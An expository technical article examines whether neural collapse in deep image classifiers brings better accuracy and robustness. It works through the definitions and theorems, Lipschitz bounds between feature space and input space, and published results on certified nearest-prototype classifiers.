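# Nearest-class-centre classification in deep networks: does it bring generalisation and robustness?

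## Neural collapse and the claim made for it

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in neural networks that classify images when training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers before picking a class for it. As training goes on, the lists for images of the same class become almost identical, the averages for the different classes spread out as evenly as possible, and the network comes to assign each image to the class whose average is nearest to the image's list. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described the pattern in networks of three common designs, trained on seven standard image collections. They also claimed that this simple geometry improves accuracy on new images and resistance to noise and deliberate attack.

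*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still repeats the claim that neural collapse can improve performance on new data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, had already called the connection "muddled" and concluded that collapse mainly concerns how networks fit their training data. Some of the confusion is about terms, so definitions matter more than usual here.

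### How a deep classifier works

A classifier receives an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark with ten classes of small photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,072.

All the layers of the network except the last compute a function $h$, the feature map, which turns the image $x$ into $p$ other numbers. That new list, $h(x)$, is the feature vector. The last layer is far simpler. For each of the $C$ classes it holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a single number $b_c$, the bias, and it computes a score

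$$\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c,$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Because the last layer is linear, its boundaries between classes are flat, and anything hard about telling a cat from a dog has to happen in the feature map.

Training adjusts the numbers inside both parts, in many small steps, to lower a penalty called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to an image's correct class. Loss is different from error, and it can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly. For example, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 classifies the image correctly, but its loss on that image is 0.51. Raising the probability to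 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.01.

Training error is the share of training images that the network labels wrongly. Test error is the share it labels wrongly among new images from the same source, and a network generalises well when this error is low. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, define the generalisation gap as the expected loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training set. With error rates instead of losses, the gap equals the test error when the training error is zero, so for the networks discussed here "generalises better" can mean "makes fewer mistakes on new images".

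The terminal phase of training begins when training error reaches zero and lasts while the loss still falls. Papyan and colleagues trained most of their networks for 350 epochs, or passes through the training images. In practice, they dated the terminal phase from 99.9 per cent training accuracy (99.6 for ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes), because several of the collections contain wrongly labelled images that can keep a network from reaching 100 per cent.

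### The four properties

The class centre $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images of class $c$. The global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training images. A feature vector can lie away from the global mean because its class does, or because the image is unlike others of its class, and a pair of covariance matrices keeps these apart. (A covariance matrix is a table that records how far a set of vectors spreads, and in which directions.) Writing $h_{i,c}$ for the feature vector of the $i$-th training image of class $c$, the between-class and within-class variation are

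$$\Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top .$$

NC1, variability collapse, is the shrinking of the within-class variation to nothing as training proceeds:

$$\Sigma_W \to 0 .$$

The formula alone would also hold for a network that shrank all its feature vectors, including the centres. Papyan and colleagues plot a more informative quantity, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger)/C$, which measures the within-class variation relative to the between-class variation. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, used here as the matrix equivalent of dividing by $\Sigma_B$, and "tr" is the sum of the diagonal entries.

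NC2 concerns the centres. Measured from the global mean, they come to have equal lengths and to form equal angles, for every pair of different classes $c$ and $c'$:

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1} .$$

With three classes, this can be drawn on paper as three arrows of equal length from one point, 120 degrees apart, with their tips at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The cosine of 120 degrees is $-1/2$, which matches the formula. With four classes, the tips are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The general figure is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

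To see where the value $-1/(C-1)$ comes from, suppose $C$ arrows of length 1 have the same angle $\theta$ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$. This cannot be negative, so $\cos\theta$ cannot fall below $-1/(C-1)$. The simplex reaches this limit, so no equal-angled arrangement is wider. With many classes, though, its angle is only slightly wider than a right angle, at about 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 for a thousand.

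NC3, self-duality, is the alignment of the last layer with the centres:

$$\left\|\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F}-\frac{M}{\|M\|_F}\right\|_F \to 0 .$$

Here $W$ holds the weight vectors as its rows, $M$ holds the vectors $\mu_c-\mu_G$ as its columns, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The weight vector for "cat", for example, ends up pointing the same way as the cat centre.

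NC4 is the property that gives the nearest-class-centre rule its place in the argument. The network's own decision comes to match the decision of that rule:

$$\arg\max_{c}\,\langle w_c,h\rangle + b_c \ \to\ \arg\min_{c}\,\|h-\mu_c\| .$$

On the left is the class with the highest score, on the right the class whose centre is closest in ordinary Euclidean distance.

Given the other properties, NC4 is nearly a matter of algebra. Papyan and colleagues prove that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, and the last layer has fully converged for those features, then NC3 and NC4 follow. The last step of the proof rests on the identity

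$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\langle h-\mu_G,\ \mu_c-\mu_G\rangle + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2 .$$

The term $\|h-\mu_G\|^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2$, by NC2. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the largest inner product $\langle h-\mu_G,\ \mu_c-\mu_G\rangle$. This product is the network's score up to a scale factor and a constant, by NC3 and with the bias that the proof yields.

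### Agreement is not accuracy

That derivation does not use the correct label, and the identity holds for any feature vector $h$. NC4 therefore means only that the two rules give the same answer, which can be wrong.

If a new photograph of a cat produces a feature vector closest to the dog centre, the nearest-class-centre rule and a collapsed network will both label it "dog". They agree, but both are wrong. A network could therefore mislabel 40 per cent of new images and still satisfy NC4 perfectly.

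The 2020 measurement of NC4 is consistent with this. It is the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-class-centre rule disagree, and accuracy is reported in a separate table. Kothapalli (2022), in the review *Neural Collapse*, measures NC4 by the fraction of training images on which the two disagree, but mistakenly describes it as the fraction that the nearest-class-centre rule misclassifies. The two fractions are equal on training images in the terminal phase, because the network classifies those images correctly. They differ on new images, which are the ones the accuracy claim is about.

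NC1 needs similar care because the centres and covariances in the formulas come from training images. Hui and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of collapse, either of which a network can have without the other: train collapse, where within-class variation shrinks on the training images, and test collapse, where it shrinks on new images from the same source.

### Noise, wrong labels and attacks

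Random input noise changes an image in a way that does not depend on the network. The standard example is Gaussian noise, a small random amount added independently to every colour value, which resembles the noise a camera produces in poor light. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, treat resistance to such corruptions as how often the network is still right, averaged over many draws of the noise.

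Label noise means that some training images have the wrong label, such as a truck labelled "ship", though the images themselves are unchanged. A network that reaches zero training error must have memorised these wrong labels. The 2020 claim does not extend to label noise, though Han and colleagues mention it as one setting that can break the link between collapse and generalisation.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has computed in order to alter the network's answer, often so small that a person would not notice it. The altered image is an adversarial example. What counts here is the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the quantity to keep low as

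$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. Adversarial training is the attempt to minimise this expression: at each step the training procedure attacks the current network and trains it on the altered images.

The perturbations in $S$ need a size limit, and two are common. The $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each colour value but lets every value change by that much. The $L_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) converts an $L_\infty$ limit to an $L_2$ limit for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cap of 3/255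 per value allows a Euclidean length of at most about 4.6, which the paper rounds to 5. An $L_2$ limit of 5 also allows a very different perturbation, in which 25 values change from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same.

An attacker can search for a perturbation within a fixed size limit or look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The length of that smallest perturbation is the image's distance from the decision boundary, called its margin in input space. The image's feature vector also has a margin in feature space, but a large margin there does not guarantee a large one in input space.

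Tolerance of random noise is weak evidence of tolerance of attacks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that where the decision boundary is close to flat, a step in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best-aimed step to change the answer, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for the larger images above. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise. A network can therefore keep its answer under heavy random noise and still change it after an imperceptible perturbation. However, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) cites a proof that any errors under Gaussian noise imply that small adversarial perturbations exist, so defending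 against attacks should also help against noise.

Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. It asks for tests using adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

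### Three claims and three ways to read them

Papyan and colleagues promise "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". Interpretability is easy to grant, since a nearest-centre rule is very simple. Robustness covers both random and adversarial noise, which the paper names separately elsewhere. That leaves three claims to test: that a collapsed network makes fewer mistakes on new images, is more robust to random noise, and is more robust to adversarial attacks.

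The paper's wording of the link varies: collapse "confers" benefits, the benefits are "theoretically-established", and collapse "tends to occur simultaneously" with improvement. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

If neural collapse implies a benefit, every collapsed network must have it, however the network reached collapse, so one counterexample refutes the claim. Han and colleagues give a counterexample for accuracy, a network that gathers its training images into a perfect simplex but sends test images to the wrong centres. The implication can hold only with an added premise about where the network maps new images. For random noise, Papyan and colleagues prove that the simplex is the best arrangement of centres, but they add the noise to the feature vectors, not the pixels. Collapse does not guarantee robustness to attacks either, because a tiny change to an image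 can move its feature vector a long way even when the centres are far apart. None of the four formulas limits the feature map's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

If collapse causes a benefit, then pushing a network towards collapse, or holding it back, should change its accuracy or robustness when the rest of training stays the same. Observing ordinary training cannot test this, so researchers have to intervene, usually by adding a regulariser, an extra penalty in the loss. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses one to suppress collapse on CIFAR-10 and see whether a different measure of generalisation depends on collapse. This approach suits a causal question, but the two networks compared also differed in training data and duration. The network with suppressed collapse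 was trained on 40,000 images for 250 epochs, while the ordinary one was trained on the official training set of 50,000 for 400 epochs.

The weakest reading is that collapse merely accompanies the benefit. In the 2020 experiments, accuracy and resistance to one attack mostly improved as collapse deepened, but longer training changed other things too. The paper's list of results includes no test with random pixel noise. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, likewise prove that NC1 and a vanishing test loss occur together for a certain three-layer network and well-separated data, but the separation of the data may well account for both.

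## What the geometry proves about noise and attacks

The strongest reading of the 2020 claim requires proofs, and Papyan and colleagues give three theorems. Theorems 2 and 4 derive NC3 and NC4 from NC1 and NC2, for two different losses. Theorem 5 identifies the arrangement of class centres that best resists random noise. (These are Theorems 1, 2 and 3 in the journal version.) For attacks, they give only a short informal argument about matrices.

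All of this mathematics concerns feature vectors, so a guarantee about images needs a further step from feature space to input space.

### From collapsed features to the nearest-centre rule

Theorem 2 is about a last layer that minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. The target score is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and the loss is the squared difference between scores and targets. If the feature map stays fixed, this is ordinary least-squares regression. Webb and Lowe solved it in 1990:

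$$W = \frac{1}{C}\,M^\top \Sigma_T^\dagger, \qquad b = \frac{1}{C}\mathbb{1} - W\mu_G .$$

Here $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$ is the total variation of the feature vectors and $\mathbb{1}$ is the vector of ones. As before, the columns of $M$ are the class centres measured from the global mean.

Papyan and colleagues then add the two collapse properties. NC1 removes $\Sigma_W$, so $\Sigma_T$ equals $\Sigma_B$, which is $MM^\top/C$. The factors of $C$ cancel, and

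$$W = M^\top (MM^\top)^\dagger = M^\dagger .$$

So once the features have collapsed, the best last layer is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of centres.

NC2 makes this pseudo-inverse very simple. A matrix generally stretches vectors by different factors in different directions, and the factors along its principal directions are its singular values. Undoing the matrix means dividing each direction by its own factor. For a simplex, $C-1$ of the singular values are equal and the last is zero, so there is only one factor to undo. The pseudo-inverse is then the transpose times a constant:

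$$W = \alpha M^\top .$$

Each weight vector therefore points along its own class centre (NC3). The score for class $c$ becomes $\alpha\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\ h-\mu_G\rangle + 1/C$, and by the identity in the previous section, the class with the nearest centre has the highest score (NC4).

For example, with ten classes and centres at distance 1 from the global mean, $\alpha$ is 0.9. An image exactly at its class centre then gets a score of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 = 1$ for its own class and $0.9 \times (-1/9) + 0.1 = 0$ for each of the other nine, and these scores equal the last layer's regression targets.

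The networks in the 2020 experiments used cross-entropy, which has no solution of this kind. Once a last layer classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its weights by a number above 1 lowers the loss further. The weights keep growing and only their direction can settle. Theorem 4 relies on a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues about that direction. They fix the features, assume that a linear layer can separate the classes, and prove that for almost every such set of features gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which solves

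$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_C}\ \sum_c \|w_c\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w_c - w_{c'},\ h_{i,c}\rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i,\ c \text{ and } c'\neq c .$$

The correct class has to score at least 1 higher than every other class on every training image, and the weights should have the smallest norm that allows this.

Under NC1, all training images of a class share one feature vector, so a single constraint remains for each ordered pair of classes. Any part of a weight vector outside the space spanned by the centres adds length without helping to meet a constraint, so the best solution has no such part. Papyan and colleagues then average the constraints into one, which gives an easier problem whose solution is again proportional to $M^\top$. This solution also meets all the original constraints, so it solves the original problem too, and NC3 and NC4 follow as before. The proof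 leaves out the bias and measures the features from the global mean, which a real network need not do.

Both theorems assume exact collapse, which training approaches but does not reach, and take the feature map as given. They explain why the nearest-class-centre rule appears, but any benefit of the rule must come from something the theorems do not cover.

### The best arrangement of centres under noise

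Theorem 5 comes closer to showing a benefit. Papyan and colleagues borrow the set-up from communication theory. A sender picks one of $C$ classes at random and transmits its centre, the vector $\mu_\gamma$. The channel adds noise $z$, which is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The receiver gets $h = \mu_\gamma + z$ and guesses the class with a linear classifier. Each centre can have length at most 1, like a limit on a radio transmitter's power. Without this limit, the sender could make the noise negligible by using longer vectors. The problem is to choose the centres and the classifier that make wrong guesses as rare as possible.

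Papyan and colleagues solve it for very small noise. Their measure is the error exponent,

$$\beta = -\lim_{\sigma\to 0}\ \sigma^2 \log P(\text{wrong guess}),$$

which means that the error probability falls roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$ as the noise shrinks. Theorem 5 gives the largest possible exponent as

$$\beta^\star = \frac{C}{4(C-1)},$$

and shows that only a simplex reaches it.

The proof first turns the probability problem into a geometric one. When small Gaussian noise does carry a point into a distant region, it almost always lands near the closest part of that region. The exponent is half the squared distance to that closest part. To turn class $c$ into class $c'$, the noise has to cross the boundary between them, and the best place for the boundary is halfway between the two centres. The exponent for the pair is therefore

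$$\frac12\left(\frac{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^2}{8}.$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks, nearly all the errors come from the closest pair of centres. So the task is to place $C$ points in a ball of radius 1 with the closest two as far apart as possible.

The previous section's argument about the sum of $C$ arrows also settles this, because it shows that the average cosine between different arrows of length 1 is at least $-1/(C-1)$. Some pair must have a cosine at least that high, so that pair is at most $\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart. A simplex puts every pair at exactly this distance. Placing points inside the ball does not help, because one can shift and enlarge such an arrangement until all its points lie on the surface, which increases every distance. Squaring the distance and dividing by 8 gives $\beta^\star$.

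With ten classes, the centres are 1.49 apart, the boundary is 0.745 from each centre, and the exponent is 0.278. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the approximate error is

$$e^{-0.278/0.04} \approx 0.001,$$

or one wrong guess in a thousand. This formula keeps only the leading term, so it could easily be off by a large factor. A direct calculation puts the chance of crossing any one boundary at about 0.0001, and nine boundaries bring the total to at most 0.0009. The two figures agree partly by luck: the exponential formula overstates the chance for a single boundary about tenfold, and there happen to be nine of them.

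The distance of 0.745 is also a safe radius in feature space. If an image's feature vector sits exactly at its class centre, no shift shorter than 0.745 can change the decision, so to this extent the geometry covers attacks as well as noise. An aimed shift can change the decision once it is just over 0.745 long, but random noise can be much longer and rarely do so. In a network with 512 features, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ has a typical length of 4.5, about six times the safe radius, yet it causes only about one error in a thousand because almost all of it points in directions that do not matter for the decision.

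Centres of length 1 at right angles to each other have an exponent of 0.25 for any number of classes. For ten classes at $\sigma = 0.2$, their approximate error is 0.0019, twice that of the simplex. For a thousand classes, the simplex has an exponent of 0.25025, and the errors differ by less than 1 per cent. On a problem the size of ImageNet, an exact simplex therefore has very little advantage over centres at right angles.

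A bigger difficulty is that the model has little in common with a photograph passing through a network. The sender always transmits the correct centre, so the model leaves out images that the network would get wrong even without noise. It also assumes that noise is equally strong in every feature direction, whereas the feature map may shrink pixel noise in some directions and stretch it in others, possibly straight towards another centre. The length limit has no clear counterpart either, because doubling all of a network's feature vectors doubles both the distances between its centres and the effect of any pixel noise.

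### The argument from equal singular values

Papyan and colleagues base their argument about adversarial attacks on a standard fact about linear equations. Suppose we recover $x$ from $y = Mx$ when the measured $y$ contains a small error. If $M$ has singular values of 1 and 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the direction with the smaller singular value becomes an error of 1 in the recovered $x$. If both are 1, the error stays at 0.01. The non-zero singular values of a simplex are all equal, so they infer "a certain resistance to noise amplification".

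A classifier, however, applies its last layer forwards, from features to scores, rather than solving equations for $x$. Here, equal singular values mean that the last layer amplifies every direction among the centres equally. This is a form of stability, but it comes from the same symmetry that gave the safe radius of 0.745, and it does not determine how far the feature vector moves when someone changes the pixels.

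In one place, Papyan and colleagues limit their claim to an implicit form of stability "in the last-layer", but they then write that they expected the whole network to become more robust. Part of the background is earlier work in which researchers imposed similar conditions on many layers. In 2017, for example, Cisse and colleagues trained networks whose linear and convolutional layers all had to be approximate tight frames, which have nearly equal singular values, and reported better resistance to adversarial examples.

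The number of layers matters because stretching factors multiply. If the last layer of a twenty-layer network stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, and each of the other nineteen by at most 2, the whole network could stretch a distance by a factor of up to $2^{19}$, more than 500,000. Real networks may stay far below such a limit, but limiting the last layer's stretching does not ensure this. The paper therefore has no theorem about adversarial examples, and the expectation it states about the whole network depends on the accompanying attack experiment.

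### From feature space to input space

The missing step is easy to state. If the feature map $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. An attacker who changes the image by a Euclidean length of $r$ can then move its feature vector by at most $Lr$. If the decision is safe against any shift of the feature vector up to $\varepsilon$, the attack fails whenever

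$$r \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L}.$$

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove this as a theorem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They call it "somewhat trivial", but the robustness claim depends on it. With the ten-class simplex, an image at its class centre has a guaranteed input radius of 0.745 if $L$ is 1, but less than 0.001 if $L$ is 1,000.

Collapse fixes only where $h$ sends the training images, so it puts no upper limit on $L$, but it does impose a lower limit. If two training images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and their class centres are $\Delta$ apart, then $h$ stretches the gap by a factor of $\Delta/D$, so $L$ must be at least $\Delta/D$. *CANDOR* (2026), a paper on medical images, gives the same inequality for a classifier on top of a fixed encoder. The closer two examples with opposite labels are, the larger $L$ must be to separate them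 by a given margin.

Putting the lower limit on $L$ into the guarantee gives a result that is awkward for the 2020 argument. The safe radius in feature space is $\Delta/2$, so

$$\frac{\Delta/2}{L} \ \le\ \frac{\Delta/2}{\Delta/D} \ =\ \frac{D}{2}.$$

The distance between the centres has cancelled out. If the two images differ by a Euclidean length of 5, the guarantee cannot exceed 2.5, however far apart training pushes the centres. Wide separation in feature space helps only if it is large relative to $L$. Khan and colleagues face this problem when they choose a target for $L$ in their training method, because a smaller $L$ also shrinks the distances between feature vectors, so the guaranteed radius does not simply grow as $1/L$.

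The same caution applies to the network's scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes the margin in input space from the class margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. If the whole network, including its last layer, has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, a gap of $m$ guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a radius of $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L_f)$ around the input. Longer training with cross-entropy can widen the gap just by making the last layer's weights longer. But doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles both $m$ and $L_f$, so the guaranteed radius stays the same, and the decision boundary doesn't move.

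### A collapsed network with a poor margin

A one-dimensional example shows how badly the step can fail. Let each input be a single number, with a training point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. The feature vector is also a single number. Consider two feature maps:

- The gradual map rises in a straight line from $-1$ at input 0 to $1$ at input 1, and is flat outside that range.
- The steep map stays at $-1$ up to input 0.049, climbs in a straight line to $1$ at input 0.051, and stays there.

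Both maps send the training points to $-1$ and $1$. With two classes, a simplex is a pair of opposite vectors of equal length, so both networks have collapsed perfectly. They also have the same last layer, which switches from A to B where the feature equals 0.

| | Gradual map | Steep map |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the two training points | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Margin in feature space | 1 | 1 |
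| Lipschitz constant | 2 | 1,000 |
| Guaranteed radius in input space | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Actual input margin of the point at 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.05 flips the point at 0 | practically zero | 16% |

With the steep map, a change of just over 0.05 flips the first point, although a margin of 0.5 was attainable. The last row shows that random input noise also causes errors, so the good behaviour in Theorem 5 does not automatically carry over to pixel noise. No measurement of the training features can distinguish the two networks, even with thousands more training points of class A below 0 and class B above 1.

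In this example, the steep map gives the point at 1 a margin of 0.95, so that point gains as much margin as the point at 0 loses. Other maps can shrink both margins. A map that switches at 0.05, switches back at 0.5 and switches again at 0.95 leaves both training points only 0.05 from a boundary, even though its training features are still perfectly collapsed.

The table also shows that the Lipschitz bound can be loose. For the steep map it guarantees a radius of 0.001, while the true margin is fifty times as large. A large $L$ shrinks the guaranteed radius but doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the steepest part of the map may be far from the image.

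A counterexample like this refutes the claim that collapse implies robustness. It does not show that gradient descent produces such steep maps. Networks may tend to learn smoother functions than they have to, but the robustness would then come from the smoothness, a separate property from collapse.

### Nearest-prototype classifiers that work in pixels

A classifier that measures distance directly in pixels does not need the step from features to pixels. A nearest-prototype classifier stores example points, called prototypes, and gives each input the class of the closest one. The nearest-class-centre rule is the special case with one prototype per class, placed at the class average. When the prototypes are images, the feature map is the identity, so $L$ is 1 and the two kinds of margin are the same.

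A guarantee then follows from the triangle inequality. Moving an image by a distance $r$ can increase its distance to the nearest correct prototype by at most $r$, and can reduce its distance to the nearest wrong one by at most $r$. The decision is therefore safe as long as

$$r < \frac{d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{correct}}}{2}.$$

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, improve on this bound. With Euclidean distance, the boundary between a correct prototype $w_i$ and a wrong one $w_j$ is flat, so the distance from an image $z$ to it has an exact formula:

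$$\frac{\|z-w_j\|^2-\|z-w_i\|^2}{2\,\|w_i-w_j\|}.$$

Suppose the correct prototype is at distance 1 from the image and the wrong one is at distance 2 in the same direction. The simple bound guarantees 0.5, but the boundary is 1.5 away. With many prototypes, Voráček and Hein find the exact smallest perturbation by solving a few small optimisation problems for each image.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their classifier used 4,000 prototypes and labelled 97.3 per cent of the test images correctly. They proved that 73.0 per cent of the test images were labelled correctly and would still be under any perturbation with a Euclidean length up to 1.58. Among five neural networks with deterministic guarantees, the best proven figure for perturbations of that size was 62.8 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the prototypes, because the prototype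 classifier's figure is exact, while that network's true figure could be as high as 81.9 per cent.

Better bounds alone made a large difference. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues published a similar classifier and used the simple bound to prove a figure of 34.4 per cent at the same size. Voráček and Hein computed the exact figure for that classifier and got 67.1 per cent.

These guarantees hold against every possible attack of the stated size. But accuracy suffers on harder images, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier by Saralajew and colleagues labels only 48.6 per cent of the test images correctly. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, which is why people use deep feature maps.

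Voráček and Hein also built a classifier that shows the gap between feature space and pixels in practice. They replaced pixel distance with the distance between features from AlexNet, an older image network whose weights they kept fixed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3 per cent. They could still prove robustness in feature space for 40.5 per cent of the test images, at the radius they used to compare with earlier work.

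They then attacked the same classifier by changing the pixels. When each colour value could change by at most 1/255, 49 per cent of the test images kept their correct label. At 4/255 only 2 per cent did, and at 8/255 none did. A classifier with a proven margin between feature vectors can therefore still fail completely under small pixel changes. This shows that the problem in the one-dimensional example also occurs in real feature maps. It does not test neural collapse, because the classifier had many prototypes and AlexNet had not been trained to collapse these classes.

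### Putting a limit on the feature map

Turning the geometry of a collapsed network into a guarantee about images requires an upper bound on $L$, which is hard to obtain. Khan and colleagues note that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so in practice no known method is fast for large cases.

Two papers give results on the Lipschitz constants of other kinds of map, but neither bounds the input margin of a collapsed network. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) estimates the constant for networks with random weights. Training to the point of collapse changes the weights a great deal, so those estimates do not carry over. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) studies feature maps that come from kernels, which are measures of similarity between inputs. For one family built from random weights, it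 proves that the map's Lipschitz constant is finite exactly when the weights have a finite second moment.

The alternative is to train the network to have a small $L$. Khan and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to each training image and measure how far its feature vector moves relative to the image. The loss includes a penalty whenever this ratio exceeds a chosen target. After training, they freeze the feature map and fit different classifiers on top, including one that assigns each image to the nearest of ten learned prototypes, one per class. That classifier is close to the nearest-class-centre rule, but its prototypes are not class averages, and the experiments did not measure collapse.

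On MNIST, the penalty helped considerably. Without it, every classifier, including the nearest-prototype one, labelled almost no images correctly when an attack could change each pixel by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the penalty, the nearest-prototype classifier still labelled about 53 per cent correctly. A different attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, needed changes with an average Euclidean length of 2.93 with the penalty, compared with 1.57 without it.

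The results on colour photographs were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the average length was 0.194 both with and without the penalty, although the penalised version did somewhat better in tests with a fixed attack size. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 79.2 to 76.5 per cent. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average length rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation, and accuracy fell by about nine points.

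One likely reason is that the penalty did not bring the stretching ratio down to its target of 0.032 on CIFAR-10. The ratio averaged 0.081 there, and 95 per cent of the sampled pairs exceeded the target. On MNIST the average was 0.028, but 25 per cent of pairs still exceeded the target. An average over random directions is also a poor guide to the worst direction, which an attacker will look for. For this reason Khan and colleagues describe the robustness they found as empirical and do not claim a certified radius.

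They also report a mistake in their early experiments. The attack was set up to increase the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty, when it should have focused on changing the network's decision. The penalty weakened the attack, so the networks looked much more robust than they were.

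## What theory says about accuracy on new data

A collapsed network can still place a new image nearest the wrong class centre, so any theorem about accuracy on new images must assume something about the images or the feature map besides collapse. Most theoretical work on neural collapse makes no such assumption because it is about why collapse happens during training.

### Models with free features

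Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced the model that most of this work uses, called the free-feature model here. They drop the network and treat the feature vector of each training image as a free variable, which the optimiser can set to anything. A common version of the problem is

$$\min_{W,\,h}\ \sum_{i,c} \mathcal{L}(W h_{i,c},\,c) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\|W\|_F^2+\sum_{i,c}\|h_{i,c}\|^2\Big),$$

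where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and the $\lambda$ term penalises long vectors. The argument for this simplification is that a very large network can send its training images almost anywhere. Several groups have proved that the best solutions are collapsed.

This problem does not include the images' pixels. Its solution is a table with one feature vector for each training image, and the model has no rule for computing a feature vector for a new image. Mixon and colleagues accept that such a model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

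Suppose we shuffle the training labels, which keeps the classes the same size. This only reorders the rows of the free-feature problem, so the solution is the same simplex with the same loss. Yet a network trained on the shuffled labels can do no better than chance on new images. A theorem about free features therefore applies equally to a network that has learned something and to one that has only memorised its training labels.

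Critics also doubted that the free-feature model describes real training. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, answer much of this criticism. ResNets are networks in which each block adds a correction to its input, and transformers are the design behind most language models. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\bar\theta\|^2,$$

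where $X$ holds the training inputs, $Y$ their labels, and $\bar\theta$ all the weights except the biases and the first layer. As the number of blocks grows, the best solutions of this problem approach those of a free-feature model in which all feature vectors have the same length. For cross-entropy, those solutions are perfectly collapsed. With squared error and no bias in the last layer, they are collapsed too, but with the centres at right angles.

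Depth matters because it reduces the weight penalty for moving the features. If a thousand blocks share a move equally, each needs weights of size roughly 1/1000, and the squares of a thousand such weights add up to 1/1000. As depth goes to infinity, only the last layer's penalty remains. The proof assumes classes of equal size and a normalisation step that fixes the length of each feature vector. For blocks with two linear layers instead of one, the proof also assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks as depth grows.

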